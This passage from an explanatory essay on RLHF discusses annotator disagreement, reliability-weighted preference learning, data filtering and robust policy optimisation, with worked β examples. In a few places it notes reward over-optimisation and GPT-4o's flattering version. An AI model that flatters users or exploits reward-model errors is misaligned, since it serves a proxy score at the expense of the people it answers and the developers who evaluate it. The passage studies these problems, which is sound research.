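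Casper and colleagues concede that no method can align one system with groups whose views conflict. They compare this to democracy, which also fails to satisfy everyone but tends to be more acceptable than less democratic systems. The comparison suggests judging RLHF by whether people can accept how it combines their preferences, which predicting those preferences more accurately would not settle.

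### What better methods have improved

Standard training treats a 3–2 vote between annotators in the same way as a unanimous one. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, try to correct this by estimating how reliable each annotator is. They assume that every comparison has a true preference, which may be a tie, and that annotators report it with errors:

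P(labels) = Σ_t p(t) · Π_j C_j(label_j | t)

t is the true preference, and p(t) is how common that preference is across the dataset. C_j(label_j | t) is the chance that annotator j gives label_j when the true preference is t. The sum Σ runs over the three possible true preferences, and the product Π runs over the annotators who judged the pair. The algorithm alternates between estimating the true preferences and each annotator's error rates until the estimates converge.

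Weighting annotators by their reliability can overturn a majority vote. Suppose two annotators who are each right 60 percent of the time prefer the gentle answer, and one who is right 90 percent of the time prefers the blunt one. Ignoring ties, the probability of these labels is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.036 if the gentle answer is truly preferred and 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.144 if the blunt one is. If both were equally likely beforehand, the blunt answer is four times as likely to be the true preference.

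The method also gives contested pairs less weight in training. When annotators are equally reliable, a unanimous vote gets a weight of 0.88 and a 3–2 vote gets 0.51. Huang and colleagues applied it to three versions of direct preference training, with a Llama and a Qwen model trained on MultiPref and HelpSteer2. It raised 32 of the 36 win rates they report. For the Llama model trained on MultiPref with direct preference optimisation, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 35.6 to 38.3 percent.

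Most of this gain came from re-estimating the true preferences. Without that step, the win rate was 35.8 percent, almost the same as with ordinary training. Re-estimation also raised the share of pairs classed as ties from 12 to 29 percent on MultiPref and from 12 to 32 percent on HelpSteer2, and training then excluded the ties. Part of the improvement may therefore come from discarding pairs people disagree on, which leaves the model with no guidance on how to handle such cases.

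The reliability estimates also cause a problem when people have different tastes. The algorithm has no outside source of truth, so it rates annotators as reliable when their labels match the preferences it infers from everyone. Someone who consistently wants blunt answers will look unreliable if most others want gentle ones. If that person disagrees with the inferred preference often enough, the formula treats their choice of one answer as evidence for the other. Huang and colleagues write that they don't intend the inferred preference as the single correct answer, but their method still scores annotators by how often they match it.

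Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, keep only clear-cut comparisons. They train a reward model on all the data, measure the gap between its scores for the two responses in each pair, and train a new reward model on the pairs with the widest gaps. Asking many people about each pair would also show how contested it is, but they calculate that estimating the split to within ten percentage points takes about 97 labels when opinion is evenly divided.

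Policies were trained against the filtered and unfiltered reward models using Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. GPT-4 then compared the policies' answers with the ones annotators had chosen in the dataset. Llama 2's win rate was 80 percent with all the data and 90 percent with the clearest 60 percent. A Mistral model's win rate rose from 64 to 75 percent with half the data. Keeping less than about half generally made results worse, perhaps because the reward model then learned too simple a preference.

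The filtered reward models were about as accurate as before on held-out comparisons, but they gave the annotators' choices higher probabilities on average, probably because they scored the two responses in each comparison further apart. The wider gaps may have helped by giving the policy a stronger training signal, as in Razin and colleagues' work on reward variance. If so, the policy could improve without the reward model predicting people's preferences any more accurately.

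Other methods leave the labels unchanged and are meant to protect the policy from errors in the reward. Wang and colleagues' robust method adds a bonus for answers that score well but that the policy rarely gives. It allows for more error as the policy moves away from the reference. The method beat both PPO and the newer standard algorithm GRPO, with a peak gold reward of 1.43 against GRPO's 1.27. Several established safeguards did worse than PPO and GRPO. Averaging several reward models reached 0.94, and penalising answers on which the models disagreed reached 1.00.

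The policy in this experiment had only half a billion parameters. The theory also defines the true objective as the average of all users' rewards, so it can guard against errors in estimating that average, but it can't show whether averaging is the right way to treat people who disagree.

Developers can also collect fresh comparisons as training goes on. Casper and colleagues describe this as the usual remedy when a policy starts writing answers the reward model has never seen. Developers who collect new labels too often underuse the old ones, but if they wait too long, the policy starts producing answers that the reward model scores unreliably. In a controlled test by Bai and colleagues, crowdworkers preferred the policy trained partly on comparisons from improved models, which supports the remedy.

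That test measured people's preferences directly, whereas the other three results depend on a language model or another reward model. Lambert warns that preference training reliably raises scores from language-model judges but brings smaller gains in real use. In 2024, for example, researchers reported that a 7-billion-parameter model had beaten GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, but Lambert says the result did not hold up in practice.

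Human evaluation doesn't fully solve this. Casper and colleagues point out that if human approval supplies both the training signal and the test, failures in the two will be correlated.

### Six parts of the gap

Improving a reward model can close only part of the gap between its predictions and annotators' choices. InstructGPT's reward model matched 72.4 percent of its annotators' choices, and by the earlier calculation no model could have matched more than about 84 percent. So of the 28 percentage points it missed, at most about 11 came from too little data or too weak a model, and at least about 16 came from variation in the labels.

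The gap has at least six sources, and each needs a different response:

| Source of the gap | What would help | What the fix assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Too little data | More comparisons | The new comparisons cover the answers that matter |
| Too weak a reward model | A larger or better-designed model | The prompt and answers contain what people's choices depend on |
| Careless labels | More time, better checks, several labels per pair | Someone can tell a mistake from a minority opinion |
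| A shift to new answers | Fresh comparisons from the current policy | Annotators can judge the new answers |
| Real disagreement | More labels measure it but don't remove it | Someone has decided whose preferences count, and how much |
| No settled preference | Repeated questions reveal it but don't resolve it | Someone has decided what the chatbot should do when people have no view |

Engineering can reduce the first four, though not always easily. Aouad and colleagues found that gains grow very slowly with the number of comparisons. A larger reward model helps with complicated preferences, but not with hidden context.

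Random labelling errors do little damage to accuracy, as Wu found by swapping labels, but mistakes that annotators share are harder to fix. Casper and colleagues imagine an annotator who always scores type A answers 1, and scores type B answers 10 when they recognise B's value, which happens 40 percent of the time, and 0 otherwise. B's average score is 4, yet the annotator picks A in 60 percent of comparisons. With more labels of the same kind, A would still win 60 percent of the time. Giving annotators more time to recognise B's value could change the result.

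Fresh comparisons help only if annotators can judge the new answers. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people checking a model's summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. New data can also miss a reward model's mistakes. If the reward model underrates a kind of answer, the policy stops writing that kind, and annotators never get the chance to correct the score.

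Real disagreement doesn't shrink with more labels. Asking 10,000 people about the cancer answers instead of 100 would reduce the margin of error from ten percentage points to one, but the split could still be 60–40. Developers could then follow the majority, let each user choose or adopt one of the other goals described earlier. The additional labels would help estimate how many people each choice would please, but developers would still have to decide which to make.

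When people have no settled preference, there may be nothing for a reward model to recover. Developers can leave out contradictory ratings, such as those for a greeting in Ghafouri and colleagues' data, but the chatbot still has to answer when someone says hello. They might sensibly decide that the answer should be brief and polite, but they would be choosing that rule themselves rather than finding it in the ratings.

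Which row a label belongs in can depend on which of Coyne's three jobs the annotator was hired to do. Anyone who raises agreement by treating dissent as error has chosen between these jobs, even if nobody discussed the choice.

### Whether an approximation needs an exact target

An engineer could still argue that RLHF doesn't need an exact target. People can tell that a chatbot has improved without agreeing on the ideal answer, and the early models did improve in the judgment of their own annotators. Schulman's phrase "locally valid" is consistent with this, since an approximation can help improve a model near the start of training even if it would mislead developers later.

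Suppose a chatbot usually answers the cancer question with a rambling reply that never says what to expect. Of 100 annotators, 95 prefer the gentle answer to the rambling one, 95 prefer the blunt answer to the rambling one, and 60 prefer the gentle answer to the blunt one. A Bradley–Terry fit then puts the gentle answer 3.14 points above the rambling one and the blunt answer 2.78 points above it. If the chatbot starts out rambling 80 percent of the time, the ideal policies are:

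| β | Rambling | Blunt | Gentle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 17% | 34% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 32% | 67% |
| 0.2 | Almost 0% | 14% | 86% |
| 0.1 | Almost 0% | 2% | 98% |

The reply holds at β = 1. Training has replaced most of the rambling answers without anyone having to decide whether blunt or gentle answers are better, and people on both sides of the split are more likely to get the answer they prefer.

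As β gets smaller, one group's gains increasingly come at the other's expense. The 60 who prefer the gentle answer get it more and more often. The 40 who prefer the blunt answer see their chance of getting it rise to about a third, then fall to 2 percent, lower than before training. Most of them still prefer the gentle answer to the rambling one, so they still get some benefit. But their chance of getting their favourite follows the same curve as over-optimisation, while the majority's keeps rising, so whether the policy is over-optimised depends on whose preferences the developers count.

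The reply works best for faults that almost everyone dislikes and for choices where little is at stake. Someone who gets the couplets about the goldfish instead of the memory joke can ask for another poem. The reply works less well when people approve of something that may harm them, as with the flattering version of GPT-4o, because they may keep preferring it in further comparisons of the same kind.

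Developers can therefore start RLHF with only a rough idea of what they want, but they need a more definite goal to decide when to stop. In the cancer example, a developer trying to please the majority would keep lowering β, while one who wanted the minority to get blunt answers as often as possible would stop at around 0.75.
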